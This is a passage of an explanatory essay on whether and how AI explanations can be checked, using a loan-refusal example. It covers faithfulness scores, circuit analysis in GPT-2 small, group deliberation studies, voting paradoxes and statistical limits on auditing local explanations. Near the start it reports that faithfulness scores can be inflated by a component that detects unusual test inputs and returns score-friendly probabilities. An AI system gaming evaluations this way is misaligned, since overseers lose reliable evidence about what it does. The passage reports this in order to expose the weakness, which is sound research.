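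Strange inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites work by Hsia and colleagues, who inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a model's predictions or its explanations. A bank could add a component that detects incomplete applications and returns whatever probability produces a good score. Applicants wouldn't notice, because real applications are complete.

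Even without manipulation, such measures may rank explanation methods differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found that researchers calculated measures of saliency maps' faithfulness inconsistently, that these differences could change the results significantly, and that the measures could be statistically unreliable for individual images. They concluded that rankings based on these measures can be untrustworthy. A regulator that wanted to use erasure scores would therefore have to specify the replacement procedure in as much detail as the formula.

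### Testing an account of the model's internals

A measure that changes only the inputs cannot show how the model processed them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying the computations inside neural networks. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, but explanations can take other forms. In the 1990s, researchers described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

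Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out influential criteria for circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. They measured performance, F, by how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and applied three tests to the circuit C within the whole model M:

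- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for any set K of the circuit's parts, removing K from the circuit and removing it from the whole model have similar effects, so F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: every part matters, because for each one there is some set of other parts whose removal makes its own removal change performance noticeably.

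Completeness is necessary because networks contain backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copied the right name, other heads did the copying instead. A circuit without these backups could be faithful in ordinary use but respond to damage quite differently from the full network. Wang and colleagues reported that their tests revealed gaps in their account.

These criteria are much more exact than the question "Does this explanation satisfy you?" An auditor might expect only one account of the mechanism to meet the criteria.

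### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked that expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit on its own and counted it as perfect if it matched the network's output for every test input.

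They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. Two researchers could therefore both report a perfect score while locating the computation in different places, or while agreeing on the place but describing different steps.

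Researchers can also start from a hypothesis about the steps and look for units that behave as it predicts when someone intervenes on them. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for computing XOR this way, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but did not remove the problem. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

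Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models differ enormously from these networks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control the model. This is right for some purposes. If two accounts of the lending model predict its decisions equally well, the loan officer can use either. But an auditor investigating discrimination cannot treat a circuit that includes the units for postcode as interchangeable with one that leaves them out, even if both reproduce every decision in the test.

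Better tests can sometimes decide the matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example similar to the loan rule, where a strong application may qualify through a guarantor as well as on income and record. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the circuit with both units but leaves A and B tied.

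If we set the input to 1 and force A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is working, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Similarly, if we force B to 0 instead, the network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. The circuits tied earlier because the first test never intervened on the units.

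### Two analysts, one model

Exhaustive tests are impossible on a large network, so analysts must choose which tests to run. Mahale examined what happens when two competent analysts make different but defensible choices. He returned to GPT-2 small and the task with the names, and varied seven settings, including how to search for a circuit, what to replace removed activity with, and which measure to use. Every option came from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, like one a company might file with an authority.

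Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations drawn at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common located it mainly in the late layers. The measure was the setting with the most influence, but when Mahale held it fixed, 59.4% of pairs still differed.

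He proposes that evidence be accepted for filing only if the most common statement accounts for a large share of the defensible settings. He considers minimum shares of 80%, 90% and 95%, but the actual share was 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

The study covers one small, old model and one task, and the statements depend on Mahale's own program for generating them. It also gives every combination equal weight, although real analysts may mostly use a few. At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones, so they were not arbitrary. Still, the experiment shows that a formal method can leave a lot to the analyst's choice. The rule for accepting a circuit rejected 77.9% of the combinations that used sufficiency and only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness.

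Other work on circuits supports the same conclusion. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score could perform worse on new examples. In one collection of circuits, the rate of such misrankings was 24.4% when the researchers replaced removed activity with activity from other inputs, and 46.2% when they replaced it with an average.

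Some of this variation is sampling error, which statistical methods can quantify. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds uncertainty bounds that remain valid while researchers scan many candidate circuits and revise their hypotheses. The bank's auditor could then report a range and would be less likely to mistake a chance result for a discovery. But the auditor would still have to choose which kind of intervention to use, and faithfulness scores are sensitive to that choice.

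### Matching the claim to the evidence

Part of the difficulty is that researchers often claim more than they have tested. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

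The bank's account of internal mechanisms referred to a group of units that responds to heavy debt. The developer might find that those units are active in most refusals, which is an association, or that switching them off raises the approval rate in a set of test applications, which is the effect of an intervention. Neither result shows that this applicant would have received the loan if the model had represented her debt as lower. The developer can rerun the application with the units altered, but they may also respond to something else, such as income, so a different decision might not be due to debt alone.

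Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer their question. The intervention class is the set of changes they are prepared to make to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state when they expect a result to hold for new inputs. On this view, switching off a circuit and seeing the behaviour change establishes an effect for that kind of switching off on those inputs, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

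This is a position paper, so it does not show that researchers who follow the advice produce findings that generalise better. But the advice is a sensible way to handle non-uniqueness. The auditor could accept several possible mechanisms if they all used the postcode, because the finding she needs would be the same whichever one was right.

### A limit on complete faithfulness

Better tests might encourage the hope of an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a result that they call a quadrilemma. An AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

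- The system works in a complex environment, where producing the right output takes a long program.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Suzuki and Wang replace interpretability with shortness, because nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read. Their proof rests on this inequality:

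−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here x is an input and y is the right output. Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives y, so the first term is small when the system performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters, and L is the maximum number of bits needed to store a character. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

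The proof uses compression. A computer can use a completely faithful explanation to calculate the probability the system assigns to every output. It can then give shorter codes to likelier outputs, so the code for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length, apart from the smaller terms, cannot be less than the length of the shortest program for y.

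Suppose the shortest program for a good answer has 10,000 bits and the system's probabilities allow the answer to be encoded in 2,000. Ignoring the smaller terms, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, which a person can read in a minute. A program can contain its output, so the shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output itself. The theorem therefore requires a long explanation only when outputs are long and hard to compress.

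The inequality barely constrains an explanation of the bank's refusal. A yes-or-no output has a complexity no greater than a small constant, so the explanation can be very short. "The model refuses this application with a probability of 0.93" would be completely faithful under Suzuki and Wang's definition, which requires only that a reader or program can recover the output probabilities, but it gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. Suzuki and Wang note that the definition can include internal states if one adds their values to the output. The limit would then be much more demanding.

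The result also rests on an assumption about the environment's complexity, which nobody can calculate in practice. Suzuki and Wang infer that language tasks are complex because good text generation became possible only with very large models, but they call this a hypothesis. The weights of such a model are a completely faithful explanation, but one billion parameters take up 16 billion bits in a standard format. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang estimate, a person would need about four years to read them, day and night.

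Most importantly, the theorem covers only complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations for future work, so their result does not establish whether a readable explanation could be 99% faithful or only 60%. They conclude that people who govern AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This changes little for the regulator, because a letter short enough to read leaves things out anyway.

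### An attempt to standardise evaluation

Researchers have tried to agree on what to measure. In spring 2025, 20 of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to design experiments that others could reuse (report edited by Stumpf and colleagues). One participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names.

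The group started from the criteria of Liao and colleagues, which it judged too technical, and added or redefined criteria concerning people. It classified each criterion by whether the evidence comes from the model or from people, and whether that evidence is objective or subjective. Actual understanding, for instance, is objective evidence from people, while perceived understanding is subjective. Fidelity, the group's word for faithfulness, is objective evidence from the model. The group counted stability, which means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, as partly subjective because people may have to decide what "similar" means.

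The participants chose different criteria for different uses and did not try to combine them into one score. For improving a model, the main measures include the model's performance and the faithfulness of the explanations, and users' satisfaction matters less. For auditing, they set aside performance and reliance and chose fidelity, stability, coverage (explaining as many cases as possible), and the auditor's actual understanding and self-reported trust. Self-reported trust is a questionable criterion because auditors can also trust a false explanation.

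The report describes these criteria in words and sets no passing scores. It recommends testing fidelity by altering what the explanation cites and observing the output, but it doesn't fix the details, which depend on the task and the kind of explanation. Its worked examples, on tumour images, job applications and intensive care, are proposed experiments with no results yet. The seminar made it easier for researchers to name what they are measuring, which is useful because 250 terms are in use.

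### Choosing the property and the threshold

A regulator can still write a precise rule. It might require that replacing the cited features with values from real applicants who are otherwise similar to the refused applicant lowers the refusal probability by at least 0.3 on average. Once the regulator has defined "similar" and fixed the number of trials, two auditors with access to the model should reach nearly the same score. Human ratings of explanations rarely agree that closely. People outside the bank would have more trouble, since they cannot alter the inputs and would need many explained decisions to estimate faithfulness.

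Measurement works best on claims of this kind. It can establish whether the bank's explanations have a property that the bank says they have. If the bank says that postcode never changes a decision, for example, two applications that differ only in postcode but receive different decisions would prove it wrong.

Experiments could inform the choice of 0.3 by showing how many explanations would pass at 0.2 or 0.4, and how often applicants at each threshold go on to fix the wrong thing. The regulator would still have to decide which consequences were tolerable. If the bank refuses 100,000 people a year and 95% of explanations must be faithful, up to 5,000 people a year may receive an unfaithful one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly it harms them and what the bank owes them.

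A score also cannot determine which property to require. The applicant with a low income, a default and no guarantor could receive either of her minimal sufficient reasons, the complete reason, or the advice that a guarantor would reverse the decision. All four are true, and the developer can verify each exactly. The advice is probably the most useful to her, while an auditor would prefer the complete reason. Someone has to decide whose needs the letter must meet before choosing what to measure.

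## Does discussing explanations in a group improve the judgement?

The regulator could ask a group of loan officers, developers, auditors and people who have been refused loans to read and discuss some explanations, then decide together what the bank's letters must achieve and whether they achieve it. Unlike scoring, discussion makes people give reasons that others can challenge, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the others. In the experiments so far, discussion gave people more to consider but did not reliably make their answers more accurate.

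### An employment algorithm on 36 sheets of paper

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in May 2026) gave the same explanations to groups and to people working alone. None of the 43 participants had technical knowledge of machine learning. Of these, 31 worked in eight groups of three to five, and 12 worked alone. Some were job counsellors or trainers, some were looking for work, and others had no direct stake in the system.

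They assessed the AMS algorithm, which a private company developed for Austria's public employment agency. It uses characteristics such as age, education, nationality and work history to predict a job-seeker's chances of finding work. Counsellors would have used the scores to help decide what support to offer, and could have overruled a score if they gave a reason. The agency never put the system into use, and the project stopped in 2021 after objections about privacy.

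The researchers wrote 36 explanations, each a question and a short answer on its own sheet of paper. The explanations covered the data, how the system worked, how counsellors would use it, and its context, such as who was responsible for it. Participants first read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm, then received four basic sheets and could ask for more detailed ones. They answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, for example whether he could appeal and whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low. They also voted before and after on whether the agency should use the system. The groups had ten minutes to reach a joint decision, but each member also voted privately on a slip of paper.

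People who worked alone got about three of the four questions right on average, and group members got about two. Several individuals calculated Harald's exact score, while every group guessed. Individuals tended to request at least as many sheets as a whole group did, and they read without interruption. In some groups, people lost track of the information or their own thoughts, and a few stopped trying to understand the system.

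The comparison is not quite fair, because 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. But one group of university graduates also failed to work out the score, so education probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In the one group where everybody answered all four questions correctly, the members were colleagues who knew and trusted each other.

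Participants' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed overall. Twelve rated it higher afterwards, 11 lower and 20 the same, although many said in conversation that they now understood more. Schmude and colleagues suggest that the sheets showed people how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. A person who sees only a single letter from the bank has no such standard, and may call the letter sufficient for that reason.

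The sheets changed votes in a group from a civil society organisation, where three of the four members switched from yes to no. One member had favoured the system until reading that it rated men above women and counted caring duties only against women, which the others could also see on the sheet. Schmude and colleagues point out that this member had a great deal of influence, and wonder what would have happened if the same person had argued for the system.

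A group of four retired volunteers shifted in the opposite direction. Three had voted against the system at first, but all four ended up voting yes. One member said that even a flawed system was better than facing a counsellor who dislikes you, and another thought AI was coming whatever they decided. One said the yes vote was only to reach an agreed solution. The group paid little attention to the sheets about how the system weighed people's characteristics. The researchers hesitate to call this groupthink, in which the wish to agree overrides argument, because the members openly voiced their doubts.

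A joint decision can also differ from what the members believe. One group of five job-seekers jointly rejected the system, although four had privately supported it beforehand and three still did afterwards. A regulator that recorded only the joint decision would have missed that most members supported the system.

Seven of the eight groups and ten of the twelve individuals rejected the system. But the participants were deciding whether an agency should use an algorithm, and nobody asked them whether the explanations were sufficient. The researchers had also compiled the sheets from published accounts of the algorithm and had no reason to mislead anyone. The study therefore does not show whether discussion would expose a false explanation.

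### When groups receive advice from an AI

Researchers still know little about how groups make decisions with an AI's help, as Salimzadeh and Gadiraju note in *When in Doubt!*. Two experiments compared groups with individuals and had different results on how much groups rely on the AI.

For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. Some decided alone, and others had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

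The groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals, and they did not understand the model significantly better. They accepted its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Some groups used the advice as a starting point, and others used it to break a tie. But groups were more confident when they overruled wrong advice, and their accuracy differed less between defendants of different races. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied less on the model, but this did not make them more accurate or fairer.

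In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students. Twenty-two worked alone with a simulated AI, and the rest worked with it in six teams of four. The AI offered an answer and a rationale for each puzzle, and six of its answers were wrong. Both individuals and teams did better with its help, but talking to other people helped more. The teams also seemed to rely on the AI less than the individuals did.

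The kind of task may explain the difference. Someone who spots the flaw in a rationale for a logic puzzle can show it to the rest of the team, but nobody in the chatroom could demonstrate that a defendant would stay out of trouble. The studies also differed in other ways, since the students met in person and there were only six teams. If the kind of task is the reason, a group at the bank should be good at catching a wrong repayment figure and much worse at noticing that the model had relied on the postcode.

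Groups of professionals can use an algorithm well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which social workers in a US county decided, in teams of about five, which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child would be taken into foster care. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to facts it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

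The score improved equity more in larger teams. However, everyone decided in a team, so the trial cannot show that teams did better than individuals would have. The social workers also used the score to help them judge families, and did not have to judge an explanation of it.

### What a majority adds

When discussion does not produce agreement, groups usually vote. In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, that each member finds it with the same probability p, and that the members' errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three members are right or if exactly two are:

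p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.216 for all three being right plus 0.432 for exactly two). The same calculation gives about 75% for 11 members and 98% for 101. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse. If each member is right exactly 50% of the time, so is the majority in any group with an odd number of members.

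The theorem gives little reason to expect better judgement from a group whose members can only read the bank's letter. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that reading an explanation does not reveal whether it is faithful, each reader has close to a 50% chance of judging this correctly, and a hundred readers together would do no better. They would first need some evidence, such as the results of rerunning the application with different figures.

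Independence is also hard to achieve because everyone reads the same letter. Suppose 80% of the bank's explanations are straightforward and 20% mislead most people. These invented figures give each reader an overall accuracy of 60%, as before.

| Kind of explanation | Share of cases | One reader is right | A majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| Misleading | 20% | 20% | 1% |
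| All cases | 100% | 60% | 74% |

The majority's overall figure is only slightly below the 75% from Condorcet's theorem. But a larger group of independent readers would approach 100%, while here a larger group can never exceed 80%. Adding readers also makes the group worse at catching the misleading cases, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch. One reader catches a fifth of them, and a majority of 11 catches about one in a hundred.

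Discussion makes members' judgements even more dependent on each other, because they hear each other's opinions. It can still help if someone contributes evidence that makes everyone more accurate, as happened with the sheet about caring duties. The regulator could keep some of the benefits of both independent judgement and shared evidence by collecting private verdicts before and after the discussion. It could also give members different evidence, so that they don't all judge from a fluent letter alone.

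The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether the repayment figure affected the model's output, but there is one to whether two factors are enough for an applicant only after the group has chosen a purpose and a threshold. The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose them.

### Yes to both conditions, no to the whole

Even a group that has agreed on a criterion can reach contradictory majority judgements when it votes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose three auditors agree that an AI explanation is sufficient if and only if it is both faithful and intelligible. They judge the bank's letter as follows.

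| | Is it faithful? | Is it intelligible? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second auditor | Yes | No | No |
| Third auditor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each auditor's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements are not. Two of the three auditors think the letter is faithful, two think it is intelligible, and two think it is insufficient.

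The group could vote only on the conditions and derive the conclusion from those votes, in which case the letter passes. The bank then learns how the group judged each condition, and later groups can follow the same reasoning. But the letter passes even though two of the three auditors believe it should fail. This method also allows tactical voting, since the second auditor could make the letter fail by pretending to doubt that it is faithful.

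If the group votes only on the conclusion, the letter fails because most members think it should. The bank will then ask what to fix. The group cannot name a condition that the letter fails, because for each condition, a majority thinks the letter meets it.

The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose each auditor is right about each condition 60% of the time and all the errors are independent. If a letter is faithful and intelligible, voting on the conditions passes it 42% of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 30%. If it is intelligible but unfaithful, voting on the conditions wrongly passes it 23% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 15%. A regulator that worries most about approving unfaithful letters might therefore prefer a vote on the conclusion, while one that must give the bank reasons might prefer a vote on the conditions.

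A better voting rule would not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give every member equal influence, decide each statement by the same rule using only members' opinions on that statement, and always produce a complete and consistent group opinion. Voting on the conditions does not use the same rule for every statement, since the group derives its conclusion without counting votes on it.

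Faithfulness can partly be tested, so the auditors can sometimes resolve the inconsistency more easily by running tests instead of voting on it. If tests persuaded all three that the letter was faithful, the third auditor would join the first in calling it sufficient, and the majority would be consistent. If tests showed that it was unfaithful, all three would reject it. The group could also ask applicants whether they understand the letter. Neither step helps when the condition is a value judgement, such as whether the letter treats the applicant with enough respect.

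### Justifying the whole system

Perhaps a group of citizens should assess the whole decision system instead of single letters. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments use algorithms, the public most needs a justification of the whole system: the data, the model, the people who operate it and its effects on different groups.

Her argument starts with how the usual explanations affect the balance of power. A counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want, but they have to take it on trust, and whoever selects it can steer their behaviour. She imagines a child protection agency that tells parents to move house or start mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, and they could not question why the advice would work. The explanation would also attribute the outcome to something about them, and the rules would go unexamined.

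Publishing technical details has a different drawback. Most people cannot interpret feature attributions or model parameters, and officials often cannot either. They depend on experts, who may work for the company that built the system. These experts can then decide what to pass on and how to describe it.

A causal explanation states what produced an output, while a justification also defends it by some standard. Pamuk distinguishes five things that an authority could justify:

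- why this person received this decision
- the rule or algorithm that produced it
- the choice of what the system should optimise
- how the developers trained it, and how well it meets that aim
- its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Most explanation methods deal with the first two. She wants officials to focus on the other three and answer for them in public hearings, legislatures and other places where citizens can object and officials can lose their jobs. The standards would come from political argument, because existing law may not cover the harm people object to.

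Pamuk's clearest example is the formula that the UK government used to assign school-leaving grades when the pandemic stopped the 2020 exams. It was not a machine-learning system. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation would have been that such a student needed to work harder or rank higher in class. Because the government explained its aims, which included preventing grade inflation, people could connect the unequal results to officials' choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts, although the formula had broken no law, according to Pamuk.

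The case supports her point that some faults are visible only across many decisions. It is weaker evidence that the justification caused the protests, since thousands of students already knew their grades were lower than expected. She also accepts that justifications achieve little without an attentive public and some way to punish officials.

The Austrian study fits her argument in one respect. The only sheets that every group and every individual asked for were about the algorithm's context, including its political background and the lack of any means of appeal. The groups did badly at calculating Harald's score, but they could still argue about whether an agency should count caring duties against women, which didn't require them to agree on one person's score.

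However, a person refused a loan still needs to know why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation, and Pamuk says she departs from Vredenburgh on this point. A bank might have an excellent public justification for refusing heavily indebted applicants, but that justification would not help an applicant discover that a clerk had entered her yearly repayments as monthly ones. She needs to know which figure counted against her so that she can correct it.

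Both demands seem justified because they expose different faults. Explaining the single decision can reveal an error in the applicant's file, but only explaining the whole system can reveal that it refuses most people from her postcode. Citizens cannot vote out the bank's managers because it is a private company, but they can more easily demand a justification from the regulator that sets the rules for lending models.

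### Who takes part, and whose opinion counts

The people a system affects are often absent when others judge it. Crowd workers judged the defendants in the COMPAS experiment, and students solved the puzzles. The US county's social workers discussed families who often never learned that anyone had reported them. Pamuk describes a risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose operators published a lot about it. Academics then disagreed about whether it was biased, but officials never publicly justified its aims to the poor families it affected most.

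Inviting affected people is not enough. Schmude and colleagues held two groups with job-seekers, and these groups gave up most often. One participant said, "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to court letters, in which they understood every word but not the context. The researchers recommend simpler language and more pictures, and want job-seekers to help design the explanations. The participants had come forward through organisations and the researchers' contacts, so people with less time or confidence were probably missing. At the bank, the missing people would include those who never apply because they expect a refusal.

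When group members know different amounts, it is hard to decide how to count their opinions. Suppose a developer who can test the model is right about faithfulness 90% of the time, and four other members are each right 60% of the time. If all five vote independently and the majority decides, the group is right about 79% of the time, less often than the developer alone. On these figures, the most accurate rule would let the developer overrule the other four.

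But the developer works for the bank, and the others cannot easily confirm that she is right so often. She also has an advantage only in judging what the model computed, not in judging whether the letter makes sense to an applicant or whether refusing people for heavy debt is fair. The group could defer to her tests on what the model computed, provided an outsider can repeat them, and give everyone an equal vote on the other two questions.

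A confident expert can still dominate questions on which she has no advantage. Schmude and colleagues suggest assigning someone to argue the opposite case. Chiang, Lu and colleagues examined using a language model in that role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Such an opponent might have made the retired volunteers read the sheets they had ignored. But a group can establish whether the sheets are true only with evidence from outside the discussion, such as tests of the model or the pooled records of many applicants.

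## Can users check a provider by pooling their explanations?

Each applicant knows their own figures, the bank's decision and its explanation. If many applicants pooled these records, they could compare what the bank told one person with how it treated others. If they agree to check only whether an explanation matches the bank's model, and not whether it is also clear, useful or fair, pooling can work when each explanation covers a good share of applicants, but when each covers very few, the group may need more records than the bank will ever have customers.

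### What one applicant can check

In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), Le Merrer and Trédan compare a provider of explanations to a bouncer who turns someone away from a club and gives a reason. The person can check that the reason is true of them and fits the decision. Similarly, the loan applicant can confirm that her repayments take up 45% of her income and that a refusal is compatible with heavy debt. But the explanation also depends on the general claim that the same repayments would lead to a refusal in every other case, which she cannot check. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation therefore cannot show that a provider is truthful when it is remote, meaning that people can only send it inputs and receive answers.

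Users have a better chance of catching untruthful explanations when they compare several, because such explanations must conflict with the provider's answers to some other inputs. Campaigners against discrimination already use this idea when they send people who differ only in, say, skin colour to the same club. But when Le Merrer and Trédan modelled a user looking for contradictions in a neural network's credit decisions, the chance of finding one was low in practical settings. They call for explanations that come with a proof, or for systems in which many users combine their observations.

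### A region and a rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many observations users would have to combine. They define a local explanation as a region, meaning a set of inputs that includes the case being explained, and a simple rule that predicts the model's yes-or-no decision for every input in that region. For example, in "Among applicants who earn €2,800 to €3,200, the bank refuses those whose repayments exceed 35% of income," the earnings range defines the region and the 35% limit is the rule. The bank's letter to the applicant includes the 35% figure but not the region. The bank would have to state the region before anyone could test the rule on other applicants.

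Several common methods fit this definition. In Anchors, the region is a range for some of the features, and the rule is that the decision stays the same. LIME and gradient-based methods imply a linear rule (a weighted sum of the features) for a small neighbourhood of unspecified size.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then define three quantities:

- Local loss is the share of realistic cases in the region for which the rule and the model disagree. If 200 pooled applicants fall in the region and the rule is wrong about 10 of them, the estimated local loss is 5%.
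- Explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss at or above a threshold, γ, which the auditor chooses. If γ is 10% and 800 of 10,000 applicants received explanations with a local loss of at least 10%, the explainability loss is 8%.
- Locality, λ, is the smallest share of realistic cases covered by any one explanation's region.

They use a threshold because an average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. A useless explanation can easily have a low loss. For example, if the region contains only the applicant herself, the rule "refuse" is never wrong, but it tells her nothing new. If the region contains everybody, the simple rule has to replace the whole model.

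The auditor, who may be a public authority or a group of users, receives a random sample of cases with the model's decision and explanation for each. The auditor cannot choose the cases or look inside the model, and has to estimate the explainability loss from the sample alone.

### Why small regions need so much data

The auditor needs several cases in the same region to estimate the loss. Suppose one bank's explanations are each wrong for 10% of the applicants they cover. At another bank, half are never wrong and the other half are each wrong for 20%. If γ is 15%, every explanation at the first bank passes and half of those at the second fail.

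The auditor can begin to tell the banks apart only when regions contain more than one test case. With only one other applicant to test each explanation, 10% of the tests will fail at each bank. With two, both applicants contradict the rule 1% of the time at the first bank and 2% at the second.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg generalise this argument. They construct models that differ in explainability loss but produce statistically identical records unless some region contains many cases. From this they derive a lower bound. An auditor with n cases can fail if

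n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Whatever method the auditor uses, the estimate for some model and some explainer will be outside the tolerances at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the required number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ.

They also give an auditing method that works with enough data. The auditor sets aside some explanations to check and tests each one on the other cases that fall in its region. Ignoring logarithms, the number of cases that guarantees success grows as

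1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The tolerance ε₁ is the leeway around the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final percentage. Suppose γ is 20%, explanations with losses between 15% and 25% may be counted as above or below it, and the estimate may be off by 10 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 2,100 test cases in each region. If every explanation covers at least 1% of applicants, that means about 3.7 million pooled cases. Fewer would probably be enough, because such guarantees are conservative, but the number still grows roughly tenfold if coverage falls to 0.1%.

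### How small the regions can be

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a geometric example to show how quickly coverage can shrink. Each case is a point with d features, and a third of the points lie on each of three spheres with the same centre. The model classifies points on the inner and outer spheres as yes and points on the middle one as no. A linear rule separates yes from no with a flat boundary, which can match a curved surface only over a small area.

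A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere, applied within a ball-shaped region, provably has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a region that covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. The table shows what this means for a rule with a local loss below 1/6. A hundred cases would be enough to estimate the loss to within about 10 percentage points.

| Features | Most the region can cover | Cases needed, on average, for one to fall in it | Cases needed, on average, for 100 |
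|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 20,000 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 0.00000009% | about 1.2 billion | about 116 billion |

A large bank might have 20,000 applicants willing to share their records. But a single test of one explanation would take 1.2 billion records, or about one for every seven people alive.

But the example is artificial. With 10 features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about three millionths of the radius, so a tiny change in the input reverses the decision. A lending model that behaved like this would be strange. The number of features also doesn't determine locality by itself. If a model had 200 inputs but refused applicants only when their repayments exceeded 35% of income, a single rule could cover every applicant.

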